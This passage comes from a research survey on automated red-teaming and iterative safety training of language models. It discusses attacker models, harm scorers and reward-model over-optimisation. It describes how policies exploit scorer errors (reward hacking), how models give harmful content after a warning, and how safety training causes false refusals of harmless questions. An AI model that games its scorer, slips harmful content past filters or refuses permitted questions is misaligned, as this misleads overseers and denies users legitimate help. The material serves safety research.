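| Llama 2 chat, before | 50.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| After round 1 | 32.0% | 15.5% | 27.3% |
| After round 2 | 27.5% | 13.4% | 26.5% |
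| After round 3 | 24.0% | 10.4% | 25.2% |

The success rates of two multi-turn attack methods from other researchers also fell against Zephyr, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. General helpfulness scores barely changed for either target. The evidence on false refusals is contradictory, because the table shows a decrease while the paper's text reports an increase of 5.62% and does not explain the discrepancy.

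GPT-4o gave the target no training signal, so it is a more independent judge than the scorers in MART or SEAS. But it rated answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5. A score of 4 covers answers that contain explicitly prohibited content but don't fully carry out the request, so the attack success rates underestimate how often the target gave harmful content.

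One of the paper's examples of a successful defence depends heavily on this threshold. Two of the final target's answers state that it cannot support crime and then describe how data thieves work. GPT-4o scored these answers 2 and 3. They are fairly general, and a reasonable person might agree with the scores, but they have the same structure as the responses red-teamers found in Llama 2 and Beaver, where harmful content followed a warning. The paper reports no human check that would settle such cases.

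Guo and colleagues also applied MART to their two targets. Three rounds reduced their final attacker's success rate against Zephyr from 74.5% to 48.5%, and false refusals from 28.3% to 25.5%. MART therefore improved safety under another judge too, though Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 6.76 to 6.46.

### Active Attacks: restarting the attacker

An attacker model trained only to succeed soon repeats itself. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) gives examples from an attacker trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which kept generating nearly identical prompts about how to gain access to a secure network. A target model trained on those prompts would learn to refuse very little beyond that question.

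Their system builds on a method that tries to sample many kinds of successful attack instead of only the best one. In the ideal case, the attacker would write each prompt *x* with a probability proportional to:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

The first factor is the prompt's probability under a reference model, which keeps the prompts natural. The reward *r* is Llama Guard 2's estimate of the probability that the target's answer is harmful. With the paper's β of 0.1, a prompt with a reward of 0.9 gets about 3,000 times as much extra weight as one with a reward of 0.1. An attacker that finds a group of prompts with high rewards tends to stay near them. One attacker trained with this method mostly wrote questions about finding people's home addresses.

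Active Attacks interrupts this process every 1,000 training steps. It fine-tunes the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, which lowers their rewards, so the attacker's training no longer favors repeating them. It then replaces the attacker with a fresh copy of the reference model and deletes the stored prompts and rewards.

The restart is needed because safety-tuning the target changes the rewards but not the attacker. An attacker that has specialised in home addresses still gives other subjects a very low probability, so it would seldom try them or learn that they now earn higher rewards. A fresh copy still writes about many subjects. Clearing the memory also keeps the new attacker from training on rewards earned against the old target.

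In the paper's sample of prompts, the restarted attackers covered 6 of Llama Guard 2's 11 harm categories, while each of the three older methods covered only one. Measured variety rose over five rounds and then levelled off. The periodic safety-tuning added 6% to the training time.

Prompts from Active Attacks were also useful for training. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from the older sampling method and another on prompts from Active Attacks. New prompts from Active Attacks succeeded against the first copy 31% of the time, while prompts from the older method succeeded against the second 0.07% of the time. Averaged over four targets and six attack methods, models tuned with Active Attacks gave safe answers to 99.7% of prompts, compared with 91.0% for models tuned with the older method.

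These experiments compare the full method with training against an unchanged target, so they don't show how much the restart contributes by itself. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, provide a useful comparison, because their attacker keeps learning without restarts. They varied whether the other models changed alongside the attacker and whether the attacker lost reward for repeating earlier prompts:

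| Training of the attacker | Variety (1 is the maximum) | Success against an easy target | Success against a harder target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing models, repetition penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Changing models, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Unchanged models, repetition penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Unchanged models, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Changing the other models increased the variety of attacks far more than the penalty did. A restart may therefore help, but it is not the only way to keep attacks varied. The least varied attacker had the highest success rate against the easy target, so a high success rate can mean that an attacker has found one trick that works.

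### How a fixed scorer's mistakes spread

The four systems check their harm scorers to different degrees:

| System | Harm scorer in training | Retrained between rounds? | Judge of the reported violation rate | Human check of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Safety reward model | No | The same model | Yes, for the first and last versions |
| Diao and colleagues | Llama Guard 2 | No | The same classifier | None reported |
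| Guo and colleagues | ArmoRM for the target, Llama Guard for the attacker | No | GPT-4o | None reported |
| Yun and colleagues | Llama Guard 2 | No | The same classifier | None reported |

If MART's scorer rates an answer containing a legal warning followed by harmful content as safe, the answer can be added to the target's training set, provided it is helpful enough. The prompt that produced it does not count as a successful attack, so the attacker does not learn to write similar prompts. The same scorer measures the violation rate, so the reported rate does not count the answer as a violation.

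If the scorer instead rates a harmless answer as harmful, the attacker is rewarded for the question and writes more like it. In Active Attacks, the target then learns to refuse such questions. The paper's examples of successful attacks include a question about treating tetanus, which the target correctly answered by recommending an antitoxin. Llama Guard 2's rules forbid specialised medical advice, so the answer may count as harmful under them, but most people would want an assistant to give it. Other examples are questions about how to keep other users off one's own network and what Spain's laws against assault are.

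The attacker therefore searches for answers that the scorer flags, rightly or wrongly, but gets no reward for finding harmful answers that the scorer misses. Training the target, in contrast, favours answers that the scorer rates as safe, including harmful ones that it has misjudged. A better attacker or more prompts would not correct either kind of error, because the correction requires a label from another source.

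The 99.7% for Active Attacks is especially hard to interpret for this reason. A model that refused every question would score 100%, and the paper reports no test of false refusals. General knowledge and reasoning scores stayed about the same, but those tests contain few questions that look dangerous. The team also limited the target's answers to 30 tokens, or roughly two sentences. An answer that began with a warning and then became harmful could be scored as safe because the limit cut off the harmful part.

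The reported improvements may still be real, since people found fewer violations after MART and GPT-4o flagged fewer after MTSA. Training against a fixed scorer can remove many of the failures it detects. But the size of the improvement is uncertain when the same scorer is used both to train the target and to measure the result. A second automatic judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

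### Systems that also retrain the scorer

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, look for mistakes in the reward model as well as in the target. Their attacker writes a malicious prompt together with a harmful answer and a safe one. The reward model scores both answers, while a separate language model judges the target's own answer to the prompt. This reveals three kinds of failure:

- The reward model scores the harmful answer highly, but the target would not have written it.
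- The target gives a harmful answer, but the reward model scores it low.
- The target gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly.

The first kind is useful because it exposes a blind spot in the reward model before the target has learned to exploit it. MART and the other three systems would miss it because they score only what the target writes. ARES first retrains the reward model on the cases it scored wrongly, then uses the corrected scores to train the target.

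The paper also tests whether repairing the reward model helps. When the team trained the target on 3,000 successful attacks but left the reward model unchanged, 86% of its answers on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, were safe. When they repaired the reward model first and used 4,000 samples, 95% were safe. The extra data don't explain the whole difference, because the full method reached 91% with only 2,000 samples. On StrongReject, another public test, repairing the reward model raised the share of safe answers from 94% to 97%. This is the best evidence so far that retraining a scoring model makes the policy safer. However, the target had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward model was a general one that may have had more room to improve at judging harm than a dedicated harm model.

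The method also did better with 4,000 samples aimed at the current model than with 10,800 existing pairs from the Safe RLHF team's dataset, which gave 88% on HarmBench. In both cases the team retrained the reward model before the target, so the advantage came from the data. This supports collecting new examples for the current model, though the two datasets also contain different kinds of prompts.

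When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a failure had dropped from 63.5% to 4.3%. They did not repair it again, because they expected that removing the remaining, more ambiguous failures would cause too many false refusals. The 4.3% figure probably understates the system's failure rate, since the attacks came from the same framework that had produced its training data. The attacks were also limited to single prompts.

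The repaired model wrongly refused 10% of harmless prompts on XSTest, compared with 7% just before the repair and 11% for the original model. Without training examples aimed at false refusals, the rate would have been 19%.

To check the automatic judge, three security researchers labelled 100 answers from the first round of attacks. They agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. This suggests the judge is reliable on the original model's answers, but the sample included none from the repaired model, whose remaining failures the team described as subtler.

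Tan and colleagues retrain the scorer in every cycle. After updating the attacker and the target, they collect new answers, and a panel of other models votes on whether each is harmful, a simple refusal, or safe and useful. The scorer then trains on the majority labels. The target gets −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal and +1 for a safe and useful answer, so training favors helping safely over refusing.

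After ten cycles, the 14-billion-parameter target's violation rate on the public JailBreakBench test had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6%. Its reasoning scores stayed about the same, but the paper does not report a separate false-refusal rate. The 14-billion-parameter scorer's accuracy rose only from 97.0% to 98.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter scorer's rose from 54.9% to 64.3%. These accuracy figures come from a test set that excluded answers on which two automatic labelling methods disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

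The paper argues that fixed evaluators cannot provide reliable safety training over the long term, but its experiments don't include a version that freezes only the scorer. Retraining the scorer on the votes of other models teaches it any mistake that most of them make, and Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify such errors.

### What leading developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI red-teamed GPT-6 Astra repeatedly, according to its September 2026 safety overview and the model's system card. It tested the model on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, much as Meta had tried old attacks on new versions of Llama 2. It also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attacker models. In these documents, OpenAI mentions fixing problems that testers found but does not disclose whether it retrained the graders that score harm during training.

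The disclosures are clearer about classifiers that protect deployed models. OpenAI reports that it added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that detect cyber abuse by reading the model's internal activity, and that it improved coverage of jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming. Anthropic's updated safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 blocked fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. For the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its own staff and outsiders had red-teamed its cyber safeguards, and concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but possible.

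These classifiers screen requests and answers after a model is released, so a company that updates them may not be updating its training graders. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company's statements on red-teaming include the accuracy of its training graders from one round to the next.

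## Simulated rounds in which the true reward is known

Safe RLHF had no run with a frozen cost model, so nobody can tell how much of its improvement came from new harm labels. Wolf and colleagues ran a similar control, but for general response quality rather than harm. They replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward, so they could compare the learned and true scores at any point in any round.

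### A large model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the method to avoid the cost of human labels. Its gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is larger because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, so the simulated preferences should also be too complex for the learned model.

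Bai and colleagues had already seen a similar effect at Anthropic. When they trained policies against small preference models, their 52-billion-parameter preference model eventually gave the policies' responses low scores.

Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a policy with 410 million parameters, and learned reward models with 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for testing RLHF methods. They first fine-tuned the policy on example answers, which gave them a starting checkpoint. Each of the four rounds then went as follows:

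1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chose the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model on the choices, always starting from the same small base model.
4. They trained a policy against the reward model with 6,000 steps of PPO, on a separate set of instructions.
5. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the learned and the gold model.

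The last step makes a simulation worthwhile because it needs gold scores for about 40,000 responses per round, and few teams could pay people to score that many. The reward model, by contrast, learns from only 1,000 new comparisons per round. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. Each four-round run took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, plus 18 hours of gold scoring.

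The rounds used new responses and labels but the same 1,000 instructions for labelling. The KL penalty also did little to stop the policy from drifting. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so even at a KL divergence of 200 it deducted only 0.02 points on average.

### Measuring the gap

Wolf and colleagues plot the average learned and gold scores against the policy's KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, which shows where the two scores begin to separate.

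Averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. The researchers therefore also compare the whole distribution of scores. They rescale both sets of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg}\,k(p, p') + \text{avg}\,k(g, g') - 2\,\text{avg}\,k(p, g)$$

Here *p* and *p′* are learned scores of two different responses, and *g* and *g′* are gold scores. The function *k* measures the similarity of two scores, and it equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards zero as their difference grows. If the learned and gold scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel and the MMD is about zero.

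The MMD compares the distributions of the two models' scores without pairing the scores of each response, so it can miss ranking errors. Suppose the gold model gives three responses −1, 0 and 1, and the learned model gives the same responses 1, 0 and −1. The learned model ranks them in reverse, but the two distributions are identical. A low MMD is therefore reassuring only if the average gold score is also rising.

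### Over-optimisation shrinks but does not disappear

In the best configuration, the gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed with every round. The first round's policy did badly once its KL divergence passed about 200, where its average gold score fell below zero. By round four, policies that had restarted from the original checkpoint kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. (Zero has no special meaning on this scale, but the contrast between rounds does.)

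Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth regardless of the researchers' choices. It remained where the policy had moved past the kind of output in the reward model's training data. The discrepancy measured by MMD rose again at that point in every round, and fastest in round one. Retraining seems to have extended the range in which the reward model was reliable, without removing the limit.

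*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had predicted diminishing returns three years earlier. Its researchers found that the gold score after reinforcement learning follows a simple curve in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The α term describes the initial gain per unit of distance, and the β term describes the losses that eventually pull the score down. Now suppose a team covers the same distance in *k* rounds, with a fresh reward model for each stretch of length *d*/*k*. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the total becomes:

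$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

So *k* rounds add β*d* log *k* to the true score. The second round adds 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. This matches the levelling off in the simulation fairly well. However, the formula assumes that each policy continues from the previous one, while the best policies in the simulation restarted.

Under these assumptions, more rounds also leave the α term unchanged. This term includes the loss from noise in the reward model. The noise makes some responses score too high by chance, so selecting the highest-scoring responses partly selects for these errors. A new reward model with just as much noise has the same problem.

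The loop is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model, one that would stay the same if retrained on the outputs of a policy trained against it. The theorem requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO doesn't ensure this, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different best policy.

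### Keeping old labels or only the newest

Each round's reward model was trained on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 sampled across all rounds, or on all comparisons so far, which totaled 4,000 by round four. Each time, the policy was retrained from the original checkpoint using the newest reward model.

Training each round on all the data collected so far worked best. Its advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the ranking was already visible in round two. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a practical guide to repeated RLHF, also uses this approach.

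The runs that used only the newest labels are more informative about retraining itself. In rounds one and four, their reward models learned from the same number of comparisons, and their policies started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses, yet the later reward model produced a much better policy, without the collapse at high divergence. None of the developers' own accounts isolates the value of on-policy labels this well, but this configuration had only four seeds.

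With the amount of data fixed, training the reward model on labels sampled across rounds was only slightly better than training it on the newest labels alone. The larger advantage of keeping labels from every round probably came from having four times as many of them. Wolf and colleagues also tried sampling so that each instruction appeared exactly once, which made only a modest difference.

The rounds were small enough that the amount of data mattered a great deal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Making four passes over the same data instead of one did not improve the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. The threshold may differ for the simulation's models, but 1,000 comparisons is very little. Safe RLHF collected more than 30,000 pairs in each round, so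 if it left out old labels, it may have lost less by doing so.

### Replacing or combining reward models

Retraining on a growing pile of labels gets slower every round. A cheaper idea is to train each reward model on its own round's labels and then combine the models. Wolf and colleagues tested three combinations against simply using the newest model:

- **Ensemble:** average the scores from all the reward models.
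- **Worst case:** use the lowest score that any of them gives.
- **Weight averaging:** average the models' parameters to make a single model.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone. Neither method matched a single model trained on all the labels, although the averaged models had together been trained on the same labels. One likely reason is that the round-one model's training data contained nothing like the later policies' outputs, so its scores for them added little useful information. Coste and colleagues had found that cautious ways of combining scores reduced over-optimisation within a single round, but they had trained all their reward models on similar data.

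The ensemble and worst-case methods improved the most with the 160-million-parameter models, and by round four they came close to the runs that kept all the labels. Larger reward models may generalise better to outputs from other rounds, which would make an old model's scores more useful.

A harm model could use the same methods, but the worst case would be the highest harm score. A single old model that mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one could then discourage the policy from giving that answer. The simulation did not measure false refusals, so it would not reveal this.

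### Restarting the policy or continuing

Restarting the policy from the original checkpoint was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the last policy was the worst. In the continued runs, the policy over-optimised in rounds one and two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Matching runs that used the same kind of sampled labels but restarted the policy improved every round.

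A policy damaged in an early round did not recover, even though each round used a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. After long training, a policy gives nearly the same response every time, and PPO can reinforce a better response only if the policy sometimes produces one.

A compromise is to start each round at a point between the previous starting point and the trained policy:

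$$\text{new start} = (1 - \eta)\,\text{old start} + \eta\,\text{trained policy}$$

The formula applies to the models' parameters. Setting η to 1 continues from the trained policy, while lower values undo part of the training. On average, policies trained this way improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the most damaged runs did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds this method could match or overtake restarting.

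### What the developers chose

| Choice | Best in the simulation | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 2 | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Keep all | Kept all, but added none for harm in the weekly rounds | Accumulated weekly batches | Probably only the newest for each cost model |
| Scoring models | Newest one, trained on all labels | Newest | Best available at the time | Newest |
| Start of each policy | Original checkpoint | Earlier model | Base model | Previous round's policy |

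Anthropic and Meta made choices close to the best ones in the simulation. Safe RLHF continued training from the previous policy, the choice that did worst in the simulation, yet Beaver-v3 was more helpful and less harmful than the model it started from.

The most likely explanation is that training stopped at different points. The simulated policies trained for all 6,000 steps, well past the point where they became damaged. In each run, Dai and colleagues picked a policy from before that point, so the next round did not start from a badly damaged model. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for any team that doesn't restart. Continuing from the previous round's policy seems to be risky mainly when that round trained for too long.

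Restarting from the base model has limits too, since Llama 2's V3 got worse at rhyming even though Meta had trained it this way. The simulation did not test individual skills, so it could not have detected this kind of loss.

### When the policy outruns the reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, examine how a policy influences its own future scores by writing the responses on which the reward model is retrained. By the time retraining has corrected one mistake, the policy may have shifted to outputs where the reward model makes another.

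They demonstrate this in a toy problem without text. The policy picks a point in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality has a single peak. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 steps towards higher predicted quality, then the reward model, a small neural network, trains on the 50 most recent points. The policy at first approaches the peak, then drifts away. Storing 500 points instead of 50 did not reliably prevent the drift. Keeping every point brought the policy close to the peak, as did using a larger network with the original 50-point memory.

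Both results match Wolf and colleagues' findings about old labels and larger reward models. The toy labeller gave exact scores, so bad labels can't have caused the drift.

Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that makes the policy account for retraining. The simplest form adds the latest change in a response's score to the score itself. If retraining has just lowered the score of harmful answers that open with a legal warning, the reward model had probably overrated them, and the correction lowers their reward further. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one version beat ordinary repeated training on 242 questions about common misconceptions, lost on 201 and tied on 374. A version that also used the simulated labeller's true preferences won 440 to 256.

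The larger gain is hard to interpret. The simulated labeller was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it preferred responses to which it assigned high probability. Correcting the policy towards those preferences therefore also pulls it back towards its starting point, and less drift might explain much of the gain. The corrected policy also refused some harmless questions in the paper's examples, such as what percentage of the brain people use. The judge's instructions penalised false statements but not refusals.

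### From general quality to harm

Ackermann and colleagues justify the gold-model method by comparing a small model that imitates a large one to a large reward model that imitates people. The comparison is reasonable for studying how a learned score fails as the policy moves away from the data the score was trained on, but it omits several features of harm labelling.

Human labellers get tired and misread instructions, but the gold model always gives the same pair the same label. Wolf and colleagues describe no added label noise. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some of their single-round experiments, but random flips are easier to average out than a mistake that most labellers share. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that labellers may also choose responses that only appear to be what they want. This error can't occur in a simulation, where the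 gold score is correct by definition.

The simulation used the same ordinary instructions in every round and included no attacks, so each round could reveal only errors in scoring the policy's new responses to familiar requests. In real red-teaming, people can invent new attacks in later rounds. Fresh labels may therefore help more for harm than the simulation suggests, or their benefit may depend more on the prompts than on the retraining.

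The gold score also measures general quality, so it eventually falls when a policy is over-optimised for quality. Even a perfectly accurate harm score would stay excellent if the policy refused everything, so a simulation of harm training would need two gold models, one for harm and one for helpfulness.

An average quality score is also a poor measure of rare harmful responses, so a safety team has little reason to stop when the score levels off after three rounds.

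## Errors found by optimising the policy and errors found by red-teamers

Red-teamers can find errors that Wolf and colleagues' simulation could not, because its instructions were fixed. Red-teamers write requests that are not in the training data, and the policy may then give a kind of response that the harm model has never scored.

Like red-teaming, policy training searches for the harm model's errors, though not by design. The prompts stay fixed while the policy samples many responses, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more common. A harmful response becomes more common only if the harm model wrongly scores it as safe and the reward model scores it as helpful, so training finds the errors that earn the most reward. Responses that the harm model wrongly scores as harmful become less common, however good they are.

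A successful red-team attack shows that the policy failed, but the harm model may have correctly scored the answer as harmful. Any team can check this as Liang and colleagues do, by running its successful attacks through the harm model before retraining it. The model needs new labels where it scores harmful answers as safe.

### How selection can undo a filter

Suppose a policy generates 1,000 responses to risky prompts, and 100 of them are harmful. The harm model blocks 55 of the harmful ones, the same share that Llama 2's threshold caught on Meta's test set, and wrongly blocks 9 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 936 responses that pass, 45 are harmful. That is about 5%, or about half the original rate.

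The reward model then chooses among the responses that passed. Harmful responses often do what the user asked, so suppose each is three times as likely to be selected as a safe one. The odds of harm are then:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.45}{0.99} \times 3 \approx 0.15$$

Odds of 0.15 correspond to a share of about 13%, which is more than the 10% the policy started with. The harm model still helps, since the share would be 25% without it. But the share rises above its starting value once the reward model favours harmful responses by a factor of more than 2.2. If the harm model caught 80% of harmful responses instead of 55%, the final share would be about 6%.

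If the policy then learns to reproduce this selected mix, and the team repeats the process with the same harm model, the harm model detects no harmful responses because it misses all those that remain. The filter therefore removes none of them, and the same threefold preference raises their share to 31%.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto measured this effect with real models in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026). They took 714 harmful prompts from public test sets and generated 256 responses to each with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, then chose the remaining response that the reward model from Safe RLHF's first round scored as most helpful. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen response was harmful.

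Of the responses that passed the filter, 9.1% were harmful when the system drew one response per prompt, and 13.4% when it chose the best of 256. When the researchers repeated the selection with a newer reward model, Skywork, using the same responses and filter, the harmful share fell to 6.8%.

The difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked the responses. For 1.6% of prompts, only harmful responses had passed the filter, so a harmful one was selected whichever reward model was used. In the remaining failures, a harmful response outscored every safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with the Safe RLHF reward model and 5.3% with Skywork. One likely reason for the higher Safe RLHF rate is that its crowdworkers ranked helpfulness separately from harm, so training did little to make its reward model score harmful answers lower. Separate labels may be clearer, but they increase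 reliance on the harm model to exclude harmful responses.

Measured as in the invented example, the Safe RLHF reward model multiplied the odds of harm by about 1.5 and Skywork by about 0.7, so the example's factor of three is high for this setup. But Wachi and colleagues also prove that the problem can become much worse as the number of samples grows. If 1% of responses are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is harmful 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 is harmful 99% of the time. A low average error rate does not prevent this, because selection depends on the highest-scoring responses.

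The experiment selected among finished responses and did not train the policy. Rejection sampling picks its training examples in much the same way, so the result probably also holds for training, although the size of the effect may differ.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a gentler selection rule, which limits how far the selected responses can shift from the mix that passed the filter. With the Safe RLHF reward model, this rule kept the harmful share closer to its starting level. With Skywork, the harmful share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% from taking the best response. Like a KL penalty, such a limit restrains both good and bad selection, and it can't identify the harmful responses that the filter let through.

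### Two preference models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation without collecting new labels. They split the comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score it. The two models' scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples.

The team built preference models and policies in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained policies of every size against a 52-billion-parameter preference model in one set of runs, and against a preference model of the policy's own size in another. Comparing policies of equal size across the two sets shows how much the size of the preference model matters. Scores from different preference models have no common zero point, so the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a held-out sample before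 comparing scores.

Larger preference models were more robust when policies trained against them. As test models, they also distinguished more clearly between weak and strong policies.

The test can detect only errors that differ between the two halves. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality *q*, an error *c* that both models share, and an error *e* of the model's own. The gap between the scores is then:

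$$(q + c + e_1) - (q + c + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

The shared error *c* cancels out, so the test reveals only the gain from *e*₁, even though a policy that trains against the first model can exploit both. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The two preference models are likely to share errors, because the same workers labelled both halves of the data under the same instructions, and most of the responses came from the same few models. If neither half contains a legal warning followed by harmful content, both preference models may learn that a legal warning means a safe response. A policy could then exploit that mistake to raise both scores at once.

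Two details of the setup make the test less informative about harm. The data mixed helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, so the 150,000-sample figure doesn't show when harm scores became unreliable. The team also cut responses off at 32 tokens, or about two sentences, so a response that opened with a long warning might never have reached its harmful part.

People can find shared errors by writing responses themselves. Anthropic's researchers prepared a set of test comparisons by hand, including one about how US presidential elections work. The better response is an admission of ignorance, and the worse one is a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The preference model strongly preferred the worse one. It had been trained only on responses written by models, and a second preference model trained on the other half of the data would probably have made the same mistake.

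A preference model can score unfamiliar responses correctly. When Bai and colleagues used one to score a few thousand responses from an outside collection of adversarial conversations with a different AI system, harmful responses received clearly lower scores than harmless ones. Unfamiliarity is therefore only a hint that a response's score may be wrong, and a person still has to check.

### Objecting to a request, then answering it

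Intermediate versions of Llama 2 and Safe RLHF's Beaver, which were trained separately, both objected to harmful requests and then answered them. Dai and colleagues, who developed Beaver, attribute the other types of successful attack they report to instruction-following, but regard this failure as an intermediate state in training for two goals at once.

Their explanation is plausible, since a mixed response can earn the highest total even when the harm model scores everything correctly. The table uses invented scores and Safe RLHF's rule of subtracting λ times the cost from the reward (its further division by 1 + λ doesn't change the order):

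| Response | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0.4 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Full harmful answer | 4 | +6 | 1.6 | −2 |
| Objection, then answer | 3 | +1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| The same, wrongly scored as safe | 3 | −2 | 3.8 | 5 |

At λ = 0.4, the mixed response scores higher than the refusal, although the cost model correctly gives it a positive cost. Raising λ to 1 makes the refusal score higher. If the objection causes the cost model to wrongly give the mixed response a cost of −2, that response scores higher at both weights. Raising the weight on harm should therefore remove a compromise between two goals, but an error in the harm model can persist until someone labels such responses.

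The published results don't separate these explanations, because Safe RLHF changed its labels, its prompts and the settings for λ between rounds. The order of events in Llama 2 fits the idea of an intermediate state, but Llama 2 did not use a weighted sum. On prompts Meta had tagged as risky, the PPO rule counted only the safety score, so a mixed response could not make up for a low safety score by being helpful.

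Another possible cause is the answer format in Llama 2's labelling guidelines, which was an explanation of the risks followed by further information if possible. A model that has learned this format, but not which information is acceptable, would produce a warning followed by harmful content. In that case, the behaviour would come from imitating good answers imperfectly, and could also arise with a single training goal.

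The failure does not always disappear with further training. Guo and colleagues' final target still showed it after three rounds of training, and so did Llama 3 when red-teamers asked for a disclaimer as part of a longer attack. Llama 3 was following the attacker's instructions when it added the warning.

That example also shows that Dai and colleagues' division between conflicting goals and instruction-following isn't clean. Following instructions is a large part of what helpfulness labels reward, so the same conflict between doing what the user asked and avoiding harm arises when an attacker asks for a role-play or for only the positive side of something harmful. In one of the paper's examples, asking directly whether restricting access to education is beneficial gets a negative answer, but when a red-teamer asked Beaver-v2 to explain the advantages, it listed several.

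The division is more useful as a guide to where each kind of failure can be found. Beaver-v1 failed on a short, direct question with no role-play or special format. A team could have caught this kind of failure by keeping a set of plain harmful questions and labelling the latest policy's answers to them. The education example is different because the model answers the plain question acceptably, so finding the failure required someone to think of another wording.

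### Searching for scoring errors on purpose

Ordinary policy training finds scoring errors only by accident. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy specifically to find them, rewarding it for responses that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. They compared this adversarial policy with one that they had simply trained for too long, using three times as many steps as gave the best results.

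Human judges then saw each policy's response next to another that the target reward model had scored lower. An attack succeeded if the judges disagreed with the reward model and preferred the other response:

| Target reward model | Success of the overtrained policy | Success of the adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
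| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The judges saw only 50 examples per method, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. In a related test with a simulated true reward, the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The adversarial policy found much stranger errors. One of the three reward models gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

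Some of these errors apparently affect normal training, because policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. The repair mostly prevented later decline, and in the simulated test it raised the best result only slightly.

In each round of repair, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, each with an adversarial response marked as worse than an ordinary one. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Adding more adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, and the researchers suspect this was because the pairs were too alike.

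The method needs two reward models that disagree, so it shares a weakness with Bai and colleagues' split-data test. The adversarial policy is not rewarded for writing responses that both models overrate. Automatic judges can have the same problem. People counted 83% of the attacks against the 70-billion-parameter reward model as successful, but a 405-billion-parameter Llama model counted only 24%.

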